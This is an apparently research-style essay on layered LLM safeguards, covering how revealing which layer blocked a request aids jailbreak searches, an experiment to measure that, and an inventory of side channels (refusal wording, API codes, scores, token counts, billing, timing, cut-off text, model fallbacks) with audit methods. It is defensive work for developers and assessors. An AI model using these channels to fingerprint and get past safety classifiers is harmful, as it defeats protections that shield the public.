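Changing the attacker can matter more than any of these corrections. The guard model's pass rate rose from 3% to 19% under a second attack with a much smaller search budget. As expected with a smaller budget, that attack did worse than the first against each of the other six safeguards, so extra searching cannot explain the rise. Of 300 attempts against the guard model, 55 succeeded only with the second attack and 6 only with the first.

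Attack success rates varied even more in other tests. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) compared combinations of attacks and defences. With one output guard protecting GPT-3.5, success within the allowed number of queries ranged from 3% for the weakest of five attacks to 97% for the strongest.

Testing layers individually is a good way to find safeguards that do nothing, but it doesn't reliably measure how well the whole pipeline works. Researchers should also report which attack produced each result.

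Alotaibi and Ahmed's method also stops working when safeguards are strong. The seven safeguards together let through none of 300 attempts on Llama-2, so there were no failures to correlate. Their tests covered only single requests, so they provide little evidence about attacks spread over a long conversation.

### An experiment that would isolate the leak

The missing experiment would run the same search in two arms, with the same budget, pipeline and harmful questions. Every blocked request would return a label naming the layer that blocked it in one arm, and one standard message in the other.

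The second arm has to hide every clue to which safeguard fired, including the label. The attacker could recognise the model's own refusals by their wording, so the tester should replace them. The tester should also hold back any partial answer and return every response after the same delay. Any remaining clue would help the attacker in this arm and make the leak look less valuable than it is. A third arm could show the attacker the service's ordinary responses, with no label added. If its results were close to those of the labelled arm, the ordinary responses would already reveal nearly as much as the label does.

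Choosing the search method is harder, because one built to solve one layer at a time may stall when the labels disappear, whereas a real attacker would switch to another method. The main comparison should therefore use a search that can take advantage of a label but doesn't depend on one, such as a language model that reads each response and revises its request. The tester can then run a second comparison in which each arm uses whichever of several methods worked best on practice questions, with the same allowance for tuning in both arms. The 507 GPU-hours in McKenzie and colleagues' study exclude the compute used to try different settings, which they describe as considerable.

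The tester should count queries to the target as well as computing time in the budget, and report success at several budgets. If two independent layers each let through 10% of attempts, and earlier solutions always survive later changes, the simple search model predicts these success rates.

| Queries allowed | Layer identity shown | Layer identity withheld |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11% | 5% |
| 40 | 93% | 33% |
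| 200 | nearly 100% | 87% |
| 500 | nearly 100% | 99% |

On the same pipeline, the leak gives the attacker an advantage of about 60 points at 40 queries and almost none at 500. The leak saves the attacker most of the work, but an experiment that tests only one large query budget could wrongly conclude that it doesn't matter.

The tester should log every layer's verdict in both arms, even for requests that an earlier layer has already blocked. Otherwise the tester can easily credit the wrong layer. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) separated a guard's refusals from those of the model behind it. The guard accounted for 0% of refusals when the harmful content arrived in a part of the input that it didn't read, and for 41% to 45% when it read what the attacker had sent. When the evaluators instead gave it the plain request behind the disguised one, its share rose to 99%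 and attack success fell from 25–48% to 1%. No deployed guard receives that plain version, so an experiment has to give each layer exactly the text it would see in use.

Zhang and colleagues point out that a developer can tell the two kinds of refusal apart without extra work, because it knows the exact message its guard sends.

The judge grading the answers should not know which experimental arm each answer came from. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, the automated judge gave a different verdict on 4.7% of repeated pairs. It also sometimes refused to grade an answer, mostly when the attack had worked. Counting these refusals as failed attacks would have lowered the measured attack success by 7 to 9 points for most safeguards. A second judge can grade the answers that the first refuses to grade.

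A first version of the experiment could avoid harmful material by having the pipeline block a harmless subject, such as chess openings. Prompted classifiers like those in *STACK* would need only a new prompt. But the answering model would refuse because of an instruction rather than its safety training, so a full test would still need real safeguards.

### How many requests the experiment needs

Suppose each arm uses 100 requests and the results are 71% and 33%. If all 200 outcomes are independent, the 95% margin of error on the difference is

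$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.71 \times 0.29}{100} + \frac{0.33 \times 0.67}{100}} \approx 0.13.$$

The difference is 38 points, and the true value would plausibly lie between 25 and 51. That is precise enough to show that a leak of this size matters. Smaller effects take more requests to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 50% to 40%, the tester would need about 385 requests in each arm.

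Using the same questions in both arms reduces the margin of error, since a hard question is hard in both. If outcomes for the same question correlate at 0.3, the margin falls from 13 points to about 11. The analysis then has to keep the pairs together, and its result depends on the questions where the arms disagree. For example, suppose the attack solves 30 questions only with labels and 10 only without them. An exact McNemar test calculates the probability that chance alone would split 40 disagreements at least this unevenly, which is about 0.2%.

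The larger problem is that requests may not be independent. The *STACK* experiments used one prepared attack on the whole test set, so a lucky search raised the success rate on many requests. Suppose success rates vary between searches with a standard deviation of 15 points. With one search per arm, this variation alone gives the difference between arms a margin of error of about 42 points, however many requests the tester uses. Ten searches per arm reduce it to about 13 points. A tester with a fixed amount of computing may therefore learn more from repeating the search than from adding requests.

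### The closest studies from 2026

No study published in 2026 appears to have isolated how much attackers gain from seeing whether each request was allowed or blocked. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) compares fixed attacks with ones that adapt to this feedback. The adaptive attacks do better, but they also use new accounts, reworded requests and extra attempts, so the comparison doesn't show how much the feedback itself helps.

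In *FORK*, Man, Shang and colleagues (2026) come closer. They studied a guardrail that checks an AI agent's actions before they take effect. An agent is a model that can use tools, such as a payment system. The attacker could read every message the guardrail sent and adapt to it. Attacks succeeded 30.3% of the time when the guardrail stayed silent or sent a fixed message, and 39.3% when it followed hand-written rules for explaining its rejections. When it used explanations that the system had learned to write against an adaptive attacker, the rate was 31.1%, and the agent's completion rate for legitimate tasks under attack was 9.8 percentage points higher than with the silent guardrail.

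This is direct evidence that the content of a rejection can help an attacker, and that careful wording can remove most of that help while still informing honest users. But the attacker could tell that the guardrail had rejected the action even when the guardrail gave no explanation, so the 9-point difference is the effect of explaining a block. The value of knowing which layer was responsible is still unmeasured.

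## Listing the signals a system gives when it blocks a request

Before a developer can hide which safeguard layer blocked a request, in an experiment or a live service, they need a list of every signal that reveals it. The refusal message is the obvious one, but token counts, charges and how the system handles the next message can also reveal the layer.

An assessor can compile the list by triggering each layer in turn with a harmless test request and saving everything that comes back, including the headers, the usage figures and the arrival time of each piece of text. Anything that differs between two layers goes on the list. The assessor should examine the raw API responses, not only what an app's chat window shows, because an attacker can read the raw responses too.

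### A checklist from software security

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software flaws that the non-profit MITRE maintains, has a family of entries for leaks like these. The broadest, CWE-203 ("Observable Discrepancy"), covers any difference in a system's responses or behaviour that gives an outsider security-relevant information about its internal state.

Three narrower entries cover differences in the response itself (CWE-204), in behaviour (CWE-205) and in how long an operation takes (CWE-208). The standard example of CWE-204 is a login page that reports "unknown user" for one failure and "wrong password" for another, which lets a stranger find out who has an account. The Tenex password flaw, with its two error reports, would also come under CWE-204, and the page-timing attack that Saltzer described would come under CWE-208.

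Applied to a pipeline, the classes give this inventory.

| Signal | Class | What it can separate | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | CWE-204 | fixed classifier messages from refusals the model writes | stock phrases in model refusals |
| Status codes and named fields | CWE-204 | any layers with codes of their own | codes that several layers share |
| Scores | CWE-204 | one classifier from another, and near misses from clear ones | scores from a classifier that didn't cause the block |
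| Token counts and charges | CWE-204 | blocks before and after the model starts writing | changes in billing rules |
| Response time | CWE-208 | early layers from late ones | network delays, server load, caches |
| Text that breaks off | CWE-204 | the output classifier from the rest | length limits, slow input checks |
| Later effects | CWE-205 | account checks and classifier blocks from model refusals | effects that arrive long after their cause |

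CWE-205 also covers clues that distinguish one product from its competitors. An assessor should list anything that identifies the brand of guardrail a service uses, because an attacker who knows the brand can practise attacks on it elsewhere.

An entry on the list isn't automatically a flaw, since honest developers rely on many of these signals.

### Wording

A classifier outputs only a score, so someone must write its refusal message in advance, and users get the same words every time. The main model writes a new refusal each time, usually with some randomness, and often mentions what the user asked about. If the pharmacology student sends the snake venom question five times, identical refusals likely come from a fixed message, while varied ones suggest that the model wrote them.

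A single refusal is weaker evidence. In August 2025, a customer of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, still received the reply "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with that request" after turning off the content filters. Jha (2025), a moderator on Microsoft's question-and-answer site, thought the model itself had probably refused. Anyone who didn't know the filter settings could easily have blamed the filter.

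The provider's customers often write the fixed messages. Amazon Web Services (AWS) hosts models through a service called Bedrock, where a customer can add a guardrail that checks both prompts and answers. When the guardrail blocks something, AWS returns a message the customer has written. Datadog's *aws_bedrock_guardrail*, a reference page from a monitoring company, lists separate settings for the messages about blocked prompts and blocked answers. If the customer writes a different message for each, users can tell whether the guardrail blocked their prompt or the model's answer.

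Some software names the layer that blocked the request. NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output* gives the error text "Blocked by self check output rails" ("rail" is NVIDIA's term for a check). A gateway, software that sits between an app and the model provider, can also name the layer. In *Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails*, the gateway vendor API7 shows a blocked request returning the operator's name for the guardrail, "prompt-shield". The response also has status code 422, so even if the operator removed the name, a user could tell the gateway from a provider that uses other codes.

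### Codes and fields

Azure's response codes show whether the filter blocked the prompt or the answer. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, a blocked prompt produces an error with status 400, while a blocked answer produces a successful response, status 200, with the finish reason `content_filter`. A script can tell the two apart from one response, but a person reading the error text might not, because Microsoft's sample message for a blocked prompt is "The response was filtered".

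Google's interfaces differ in how clearly they show whether a filter blocked the prompt or the answer. *Safety and content filters*, which covers the Gemini models on Google Cloud, describes separate fields for the reason a prompt was blocked and the reason an answer was blocked. An older interface for the same models, as Google documented it in November 2025, made the same distinction. In the newer Interactions API, which *Safety settings* covers, the error code `safety` can refer to either the input or the response, while `jailbreak`, `prohibited_content` and `blocklist` apply only to input. An assessor has to check every interface to the same model, because an attacker can choose the one that reveals most.

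Google also lets the caller set a threshold for each adjustable filter, and these filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later. A caller can therefore send the same request with a filter on and then off, and attribute any consistent difference to that filter without relying on a response field. Google's built-in protections, such as those for child safety, stay on whatever the settings, so a caller can't isolate them this way.

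When a classifier blocks a request, Anthropic returns a stop reason and a category with status 200. These look the same whether the block comes before any output or in the middle of an answer. The category gives only a policy area, so `bio` doesn't show whether the user's question or the model's answer triggered the classifier. Every entry in an inventory needs a date because these fields change over time. In September 2025, for example, Anthropic returned the stop reason with no further explanation.

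Anthropic's documents differ on how the system signals a refusal by the model itself. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, June 2026), the source for the codes described earlier, gives model refusals the same stop reason as classifier blocks. *Handle streaming refusals* (Anthropic, as of November 2026) lists them as ordinary text. If the later document is right, the stop reason alone shows whether a classifier or the model refused the request. An assessor can check this with a test request that the model refuses but the classifiers don't block.

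OpenAI's Chat Completions interface returns the finish reason `content_filter` when OpenAI's filters have removed content. It also reports token probabilities for refusals separately from those for ordinary content. In the OpenAI forum thread *Why do models block normal requests as out-of-policy content?*, one developer distinguishes a status 400 error from a response that contains the model's refusal, though this is personal experience and not official documentation.

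On Bedrock, a block changes the stop reason to `guardrail_intervened`, according to Barking Iguana's *Lab 02 — Put a Guardrail in front of a Bedrock model*, a personal tutorial. A developer can also ask for a trace, a detailed record of what the guardrail did. AWS's *GuardrailTraceAssessment* lists separate entries for the input assessment, the output assessments, the reason for the action and the model's output, so the trace can show which layer blocked the request even if the customer has made both block messages identical.

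The table gives the main responses that a developer receives.

| Interface | Documentation as of | Blocked input | Blocked output | Model refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Messages API | 23–24 Nov 2026 | status 200, stop reason `refusal`, usually a category, no output tokens | same fields, sometimes after partial text | ordinary text |
| OpenAI Chat Completions | 2 Sep 2026; user post undated | status 400 (user post) | finish reason `content_filter` | refusal text in the response (user post) |
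| Azure OpenAI | 26 Apr 2026 | status 400, code `content_filter` | status 200, finish reason `content_filter` | ordinary text (inferred) |
| Gemini Interactions API | 27 Oct 2026 | status 400, code `safety` or an input-only code | status 400, code `safety` | ordinary text (inferred) |
| Gemini on Google Cloud | 25 Jul 2026 | `blockReason` in the prompt feedback | finish reason such as `SAFETY`, text removed | ordinary text (inferred) |
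| Bedrock with a guardrail | 3 Sep 2026; tutorial undated | customer's message for prompts, stop reason `guardrail_intervened` (tutorial) | customer's message for answers, or masked text, same stop reason (tutorial) | ordinary text (inferred) |

The inferred entries are based on the providers' definitions of their codes. The codes describe what a filter did, so a refusal that the model writes should have the same code as any other answer.

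### What the person at the screen sees

The end user of an app built on one of these interfaces sees only what the developer passes on. One developer may replace every error message with "Something went wrong", while another may show the provider's error in full. The provider's own products give clearer signals.

When the Claude apps switch a blocked Fable 5 request to an Opus model, they label the answer with that model's name, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, as of October 2026. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead. The label can reveal the likely category, because biology and chemistry requests currently go to Opus 5 and offensive cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8. The student could tell from the label alone that a biology or chemistry classifier had reacted.

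Google AI Studio, a tool for trying out Gemini, displays "Content blocked". According to Google's October 2026 documentation, holding the pointer over those words shows the category of harm and its estimated probability. The error code `safety` includes neither the category nor the probability.

### Scores, token counts and bills

A score can help an attacker more than a label, because it may show that a revised request came closer to passing even though it was still blocked. Google Cloud's sample response for a blocked answer includes probability and severity scores for four kinds of harm. Google describes the scores as rounded to one decimal place, but the sample includes a probability of 0.95422274. Assessors should record what a service actually returns, since eight decimal places show small improvements that rounding to one would hide.

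Some responses contain verdicts even when the request isn't blocked. Microsoft's *Guardrail annotations (classic)*, as of March 2026, describes separate results for the prompt and the answer, each with a severity level from "safe" to "high" for every category of harm. Annotations can cover filters that the customer has set not to block. The assessor's test set should therefore include requests that pass as well as blocked ones.

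OpenAI can also return separate moderation results for the input and the output alongside an answer, according to its August 2026 documentation. The model still writes its answer, so a high moderation score doesn't show which layer blocked a request. The moderation model may not be the classifier that protects the pipeline.

One field in Azure's responses shows when the content filter did not run. If the filter is down or too slow, the request goes through without it, and the response contains the message "The contents are not filtered". Microsoft tells developers to check for this message, which is useful if they want to withhold unchecked answers. An attacker with the same access learns that there is currently one fewer safeguard to get past.

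Token counts show whether the model had started writing. Anthropic's sample refusal lists 412 input tokens and no output tokens, as expected for a block before the answer began. If the block comes partway through an answer, the count can reveal how much the model had written even when the user can't see the text. This happens when a developer has set up a fallback model and asked for the answer in one piece, because Anthropic then leaves out the blocked model's partial answer but still reports its output tokens. The Google Cloud sample for a blocked answer reveals less, since the prompt and the total are both 38 tokens.

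Billing can partly identify a block's category even when the response fields don't. As of November 2026, Anthropic charges for early blocks in only three categories: biology, the development of competing AI models, and extraction of the model's reasoning. Early blocks for cybersecurity or general harms, or with no category, are free. If Anthropic removed the category field, users could still tell from the charge which of these two groups an early block belonged to. This signal also depends on the date, since in June Bricken and colleagues described input tokens as free for every block before output.

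A billing field can also reveal when a block occurred. In the June guide, a developer who retried a blocked request on another model could claim a credit, and the response included an extra flag, `fallback_has_prefill_claim`, if the block had come partway through the answer.

### Response time

A script can use response time to identify which safeguard blocked a request, even when every safeguard returns the same message. Suppose an input classifier takes 0.2 seconds, the model then writes 50 tokens a second, and an output classifier checks the completed answer. A block by the input classifier arrives after 0.2 seconds, and a 30-token refusal from the model is complete after 0.8 seconds. If the output classifier blocks a 300-token answer, the user waits more than six seconds.

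These timing differences are less clear in real pipelines. Some start the model while the input classifier is still checking the request, then discard the model's output if the classifier blocks the request. AWS describes discarding the model's inference after an input block, which would fit this design. An output classifier's block on a short answer may also arrive sooner than a long refusal from the model. Server load and network delays add noise to all response times.

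Streaming makes some delays easier to detect. In a comparison by NVIDIA, streaming cut the average time to the first token by about 85% and its standard deviation by about 93%. Because ordinary responses then vary so little, an unusually fast or slow one stands out more. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a default mode that holds back each piece of an answer until the guardrail has scanned it. This delays allowed answers as well as blocked ones, so an assessor has to measure both.

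A fallback adds a delay. If a classifier blocks a streamed request before any output and the developer has set up a fallback model, Anthropic doesn't start the stream until the fallback attempt begins. The time to the first byte then includes the failed attempt, so an answer from Opus after a block should start later than the same answer to a request sent directly to Opus.

Outsiders can measure differences like these. Song, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*, studied caches, which speed up a service by reusing earlier work. They could tell from response times whether one open-source cache had reused an answer, with 81.4% accuracy after one trial and 95.4% after five. The figures show how quickly repetition can improve a noisy signal, but they don't carry over to safeguards, where the time gap may be larger or smaller.

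The same caches can distort an assessor's measurements. If a service has already processed the beginning of a prompt, the response to a second copy may arrive faster, whichever layer blocks it. The assessor should therefore vary the opening words of the test requests, or compare only requests that have had the same chance to be cached. The number of repetitions an outsider needs has to be measured on the particular service.

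### Text that breaks off

When an answer stops mid-sentence, the output classifier has usually blocked it. The cutoff also shows roughly where in the answer the problem is, which no status code in the table does. When an app streams from Azure, Microsoft sends each segment when it is ready and stops if the filter detects something it should block.

How precisely the break locates the passage depends on how the classifier checks text. The default settings in NVIDIA's comparison checked 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words) at a time, plus 50 tokens of earlier context. If the service shows text before checking it, the passage is probably among the last words the user saw. If the service holds back each piece until it passes the check, as Bedrock does by default, the passage is in the next piece, which the user never sees.

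An answer that stops partway can look like an output block when something else caused it. The answer may have reached its length limit, which the finish reason normally shows. The connection may have failed, in which case there may be no finish reason. Or an input classifier running alongside the model may have blocked the request only after the answer had started. The answer should then stop after about the same delay each time, regardless of how much text has appeared. An output classifier should instead stop it near the same kind of passage, even if the model takes longer to get there.

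Without streaming, the partial text normally disappears. Google clears the content of a blocked answer, and Microsoft returns none except in rare cases with long responses. But Azure lets a developer request several answers at once and gives each its own finish reason. If two answers arrive in full and the third has the finish reason `content_filter`, the prompt must have passed the input filter, so the output filter blocked the third answer.

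A guardrail on Bedrock can also mask sensitive information in an answer and let the rest through. The visible gap shows the user that an output check fired, even though the system did not block the answer.

### What happens afterwards

The next turn of a conversation can show whether a classifier or the model refused a request. Anthropic tells developers to remove or rephrase a turn that a classifier refused, because continuing without doing so leads to further refusals. Suppose the service refuses the student's question, and the student then asks for the capital of Peru in the same conversation. If the service refuses that too, a classifier has probably reacted to the earlier question, which is still in the history. If the model itself had declined the first question, it would probably answer "Lima" to the second.

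A switch to another model is stronger evidence when the provider documents what triggers it. In Claude's API, Anthropic runs the fallback model only after a classifier blocks a request, not after rate limits or server errors. The response includes the name of the model that answered and a content block marking the switch, with the category of the refusal. An undisclosed switch would be harder to detect, but it raises other problems for honest users.

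The switch can also outlast the request that caused it. For about an hour, Anthropic sends later requests in the same conversation straight to the fallback model, if those requests have fallback enabled. The responses still name the model but have no block marking a change. The original model never processes these requests, so the responses provide no new evidence about its classifiers. An assessor who sends twenty test requests in one conversation may have tested the original model only once, so each trial needs a fresh conversation. In the Claude apps, the model picker stays on Opus until the user changes it back.

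Account measures are easy to recognise but hard to trace to a cause. For example, OpenAI's "identifier blocked" error clearly identifies the account check. A warning email that arrives days later shows that some earlier requests raised concern, but it may not show which ones or which classifier flagged them. The assessor should keep test accounts running long enough to see such delayed effects and compare those accounts with others that have sent only ordinary traffic.

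### Five observations of one blocked request

Suppose the student uses a study app built on an imaginary service. The service returns an error code for restricted accounts and server faults, and the stop reason `refusal` for both classifier blocks and model refusals. The student asks the snake venom question, and the answer stops early. At first there are six possible causes: the account check, the input classifier, the model, the output classifier, a length limit and a server fault.

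| Observation | What it rules out | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The status code is 200 | account check, server fault | input classifier, model, output classifier, length limit |
| The stop reason is `refusal` | length limit | input classifier, model, output classifier |
| The usage record lists 58 output tokens | an input block before the model started | late input block, model, output classifier |
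| The text ends "by blocking an enzyme that" | model refusal, which would finish its sentence | late input block, output classifier |
| The stream stopped after 2.4 seconds, and no input block in 200 earlier tests took longer than 0.6 | late input block, in all likelihood | output classifier |

The status code and the stop reason are useful here only because the service documents what they mean. The timing requires a baseline, which the assessor must measure beforehand and again when the service changes. An unusually busy server could delay an input verdict to 2.4 seconds, so a careful assessor would send the question again before relying on the timing.

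Hiding the unfinished sentence would only partly help. If the service replaced it with a standard message and changed nothing else, an attacker could still use the other four observations to rule out the input classifier, but would have to solve the model and the output classifier jointly, as in the earlier example of a partial leak.

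## Measuring how well outsiders can tell which layer blocked

Five observations were enough to trace one blocked snake venom question to the output classifier, but one example doesn't show how often an outsider could do the same. A developer can measure this on its own system because its logs record which layer blocked each request. The audit described here tests how often a simple program, the guesser, can identify the blocking layer from what a user receives. It measures only what the responses reveal, and measuring how much that helps an attack requires the two-arm experiment described earlier.

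### Setting up the audit

The audit has four steps.

1. Send a fixed set of test requests from an ordinary customer account, in random order.
2. Inside the service, log which layer blocked each request.
3. Separately, save everything the user receives.
4. Train the guesser on half of the blocked requests and test it on the other half.

The test set needs many requests that each layer will block, which an ordinary collection of harmful prompts won't provide. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) protected a small language model with Jev, a model that returns a probability for a yes-or-no question. They tested 970 prompts, 720 of them labelled harmful. Jev blocked 662 prompts at the input, the language model refused 15, and Jev blocked 13 answers. At that rate, a developer would need about 30,000 prompts to collect 400 blocked answers.

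Testing is quicker on a copy of the service that blocks harmless subjects, as in the first version of the two-arm experiment. Each classifier needs its own subject, such as chess openings for the input classifier and answers that name a capital city for the output classifier. The question "Where does Peru's government sit?" would then pass the input classifier, but its answer would trigger the output classifier. These test rules have to run inside the usual classifiers, because a keyword filter in front of them would respond faster and create a timing difference that the real service doesn't have. The model's own refusals should still come from its safety training.

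Requests meant to trigger different layers should have similar lengths. Otherwise the guesser could tell them apart by the extra time long requests take to process, which has nothing to do with the layer. The auditor should also send the requests in random order. If all the input blocks were triggered in the morning and all the output blocks at night, the guesser could tell them apart by differences in server load. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) randomised the order when they tested 17 commercial providers for cached prompts in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*.

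The labels in the log also need checking. A classifier block leaves a definite entry, but someone has to decide whether the model's text counts as a refusal. Cognetti and Krishnamachari searched for 14 typical refusal patterns. When they gave the unprotected model harmless prompts, this method flagged three responses as refusals, but one was an answer about pineapples joining political parties.

If two layers react to the same request, the auditor needs a rule for which one to record. Han (2026), in *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, labelled attacks on AI agents by the layer that decided the outcome. When the agent's software blocked an action and the model then also refused, Han credited the software.

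### Reading the guesser's results

One suitable guesser compares a new response with the most similar ones in the training half and picks the layer that blocked most of them. Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2019) show in *F-BLEAU* that with enough examples, the error rate of such methods approaches the lowest any outsider could achieve. They also explain that no method learns fastest on every system, so an auditor should try several. With limited data, a low score may only mean that the guesser is poor and that an attacker might do better.

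Suppose the test half contains 200 blocks from each layer. A confusion matrix shows how often the guesser chose each answer for each true layer.

| True layer | Guessed input classifier | Guessed model | Guessed output classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | 180 | 12 | 8 |
| Model | 10 | 110 | 80 |
| Output classifier | 6 | 70 | 124 |

The guesser is right 414 times out of 600, or 69%. Chance is 33% here because the layers are equally common. In general, the baseline is the accuracy of always naming the most common layer.

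The guesser tells some pairs of layers apart much better than others, which the 69% does not show. It recognises most input blocks but often confuses the model with the output classifier. *Bayes Security* (Chatzikokolakis, Cherubin and colleagues, 2020) argues for measuring a leak by the two secrets that are easiest to tell apart, which in a pipeline are two layers.

A convenient scale for one pair comes from Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Isonomy*, a study of how response times reveal cached prompts. Suppose two possibilities are equally likely and an outsider sees one response. If the outsider's best guess is right with probability at most

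$$\frac{1+\varepsilon}{2},$$

then $\varepsilon$ is the *single-probe advantage*. At 0, the outsider can do no better than toss a coin. At 1, the outsider can always be right.

The confusion matrix gives a rough estimate of the advantage for each pair of layers. To separate the input classifier from the output classifier, an auditor can count every guess other than "input classifier" as a guess of the output classifier. The guesser is then right 374 times out of 400, an advantage of 0.87. The same method gives an advantage of 0.85 for the input classifier and the model, but only 0.22 for the model and the output classifier. The auditor can refine these estimates by training a separate guesser for each pair.

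### Measuring the leak in bits

Mutual information measures how much a response reduces uncertainty about the blocking layer, on average. Write $L$ for the layer and $O$ for everything the user observes. If layer $l$ accounts for a share $p_l$ of blocks, the uncertainty before the response arrives is

$$H(L) = -\sum_l p_l \log_2 p_l,$$

measured in bits. Let $H(L\mid O)$ be the average uncertainty left after the user has seen the response. The mutual information is the difference between the two:

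$$I(L;O) = H(L) - H(L\mid O).$$

If three layers are equally likely to have blocked a request, an outsider starts with $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits of uncertainty about which one did. A response that names the layer reveals all 1.58 bits.

Suppose the developer makes the text uniform, but input blocks still arrive sooner than the others. One third of blocks are fast, and the user knows they came from the input classifier. The other two thirds are slow and are equally likely to have come from either of the other two layers, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. The average uncertainty left is therefore $\tfrac{2}{3}\times 1 \approx 0.67$ bits, and a block still reveals 0.92 bits on average. The user guesses correctly every time after a fast block and half the time after a slow one, so two in three guesses are right, compared with one in three without any information.

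Attack effort isn't proportional to the number of bits leaked. In this example, timing still reveals 58% of the original information, but in the earlier search example, a partial leak like this one made the attacker's search about 34 times longer than a full leak did.

Mutual information can also reveal a leak that accuracy misses. Suppose 90% of blocks come from the input classifier, and a response is slow for 10% of input blocks and 50% of the others. After a slow response, the input classifier is still the best guess, so accuracy stays at 90%. But the chance that the request reached a later layer has risen from 10% to 36%, which is useful to an attacker. The mutual information is small but nonzero, at about 0.06 bits. Cherubin and colleagues explain that accuracy corresponds to an attacker with a single guess and mutual information to one who can keep guessing, so an auditor should report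 both.

### How repeated requests overcome noise

Response times vary for many reasons, but an attacker can often detect even a small difference between layers by sending the same request many times and averaging the response times.

Suppose two layers' average response times differ by $\Delta$, and the times for each layer follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The attacker averages $n$ responses and guesses the slower layer if the result is above the midpoint. The average of $n$ independent responses has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. The guess is wrong only if the average misses its true value by more than $\Delta/2$ in the wrong direction. To keep the error rate at 5%, that distance has to equal 1.645 standard deviations of the average, which gives

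$$n = \left(\frac{2 \times 1.645\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2.$$

For a 50 ms difference and a standard deviation of 200 ms, $n$ is about 173. The attacker identifies the correct layer 55% of the time after one response and 95% of the time after 173 responses.

Timing differences between real layers could be much smaller or larger than 50 ms. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) cites running times of 4 to 1,430 ms per turn for different guard models. If the difference between two layers equaled a guard's whole running time, and the standard deviation were still 200 ms, an attacker would need the following numbers of repeats.

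| Difference in mean | Correct after one response | Single-probe advantage | Repeats for 5% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 ms | 50.4% | 0.01 | about 27,000 |
| 50 ms | 55% | 0.10 | 173 |
| 200 ms | 69% | 0.38 | 11 |
| 1,430 ms | over 99.9% | nearly 1 | 1 |

Adding a random delay to every response, with the same 200 ms spread, would only double the number of repeats an attacker needs. For the 50 ms difference, an attacker who stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough, instead of always sending 173 requests, needs about half as many on average.

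The formula assumes the repeats are independent. Requests sent close together often face the same server load, and averaging can't remove a delay they all share. Even if the correlation between any two repeats is only 0.05, the standard deviation of the average never falls below about 45 ms. The error rate for a 50 ms difference then stays at about 29%, however many requests the attacker sends.

But the attacker may be able to correct for the load. Sun and Xiao adjusted each response time by the median of others from the same 30-second window. Without protection, this gave an upper bound of 0.446 on the single-probe advantage for long cached prompts, compared with 0.19 to 0.25 in their main tests, which didn't use the adjustment. Some services also report their own processing time, so the attacker doesn't have to average out network delays. Gu and colleagues found these times in responses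 from more than half of the services they tested, often in undocumented headers.

Repeats may also not be independent because the first request can change the system, for example by putting the prompt in a cache. Song and colleagues cleared the cache between trials by sending batches of unrelated requests. The pipeline's responses may also change because the model's answers vary or the provider restricts the account. An auditor should therefore send real series of repeats and measure how quickly the guesser improves, instead of relying on the formula alone.

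### What a clean result can miss

An audit with too few requests can miss a useful leak. Gu and colleagues collected 250 response times for prompts that should have been in the cache and 250 for new ones. They compared the two groups with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between the shares of responses that have arrived by any given time. That gap equals the single-probe advantage of the best cut-off time, measured on the same data.

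The study publicly named providers, so it required very strong evidence, with a false-alarm probability of at most one in 100 million. With 250 response times per group, the gap must exceed about 0.27 to meet that threshold. A developer looking for its own leaks has more reason to worry about missing one, so it needs a less strict test.

Sun and Xiao's procedure suits this purpose better. They chose a cut-off time on half of their data and measured its advantage on the other half, then resampled the results to get a 95% upper bound on that advantage. Chance alone pushes this bound above zero, so they simulated how high it would go if there were no leak. In 95% of simulations, it stayed below 0.088 with 1,000 probes per case and below 0.029 with 7,400. They treated a leak as undetectable if the upper bound was no higher than these noise levels.

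Such a result limits what one response can reveal, but an attacker may send many requests. If response times are normally distributed, an attacker with an advantage of 0.088 can reach a 5% error rate after about 220 independent repeats. With an advantage of 0.029, the attacker needs about 2,000. The size of the audit should therefore depend on how many repeats the service allows.

The auditor also needs a positive control, a known difference that the audit should detect. For example, the auditor could delay every block from one layer by 50 ms in the test copy. If the guesser misses this delay, finding no difference on the real service is weak evidence that none exists. When Sun and Xiao tested whether customers of three commercial services could notice other people's long prompts, they first checked the response time of the long prompt itself. The response time revealed the extra work with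 an advantage of at least 0.76, so their method could detect a large effect.

### Testing channels separately and together

The auditor should first train a guesser on one signal at a time, such as wording, status codes, token counts or timing, to find which ones need fixing. One signal can reveal a fact that another does not. Gu and colleagues could not detect DeepSeek's cache from response times, but DeepSeek's responses included the number of tokens that had come from the cache.

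Next, the auditor should train a guesser on all the signals together, because two signals that look harmless separately can reveal the layer when combined. Suppose the model writes 20 to 200 tokens before it finishes a refusal or the output classifier blocks its answer, with every length equally likely in both cases. The user sees the same standard message each time, but the usage record includes the token count. If the model writes 50 tokens a second and an output block takes 0.2 seconds longer, the user can tell which layer acted by comparing the response time with the token count.

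The token count alone doesn't help a user tell which layer blocked a request, because it varies in the same way for both layers. Total time varies by more than three seconds, which hides the extra 0.2 seconds, so the best guess from time alone is right only 53% of the time. A user with both can divide the token count by 50 and subtract the result from the total time. If there is no other noise, the remainder identifies the layer every time.

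Chatzikokolakis and colleagues prove a limit on what two channels reveal together. If their single-probe advantages for the easiest pair of layers are $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$, the combined advantage is at most

$$1-(1-\varepsilon_1)(1-\varepsilon_2).$$

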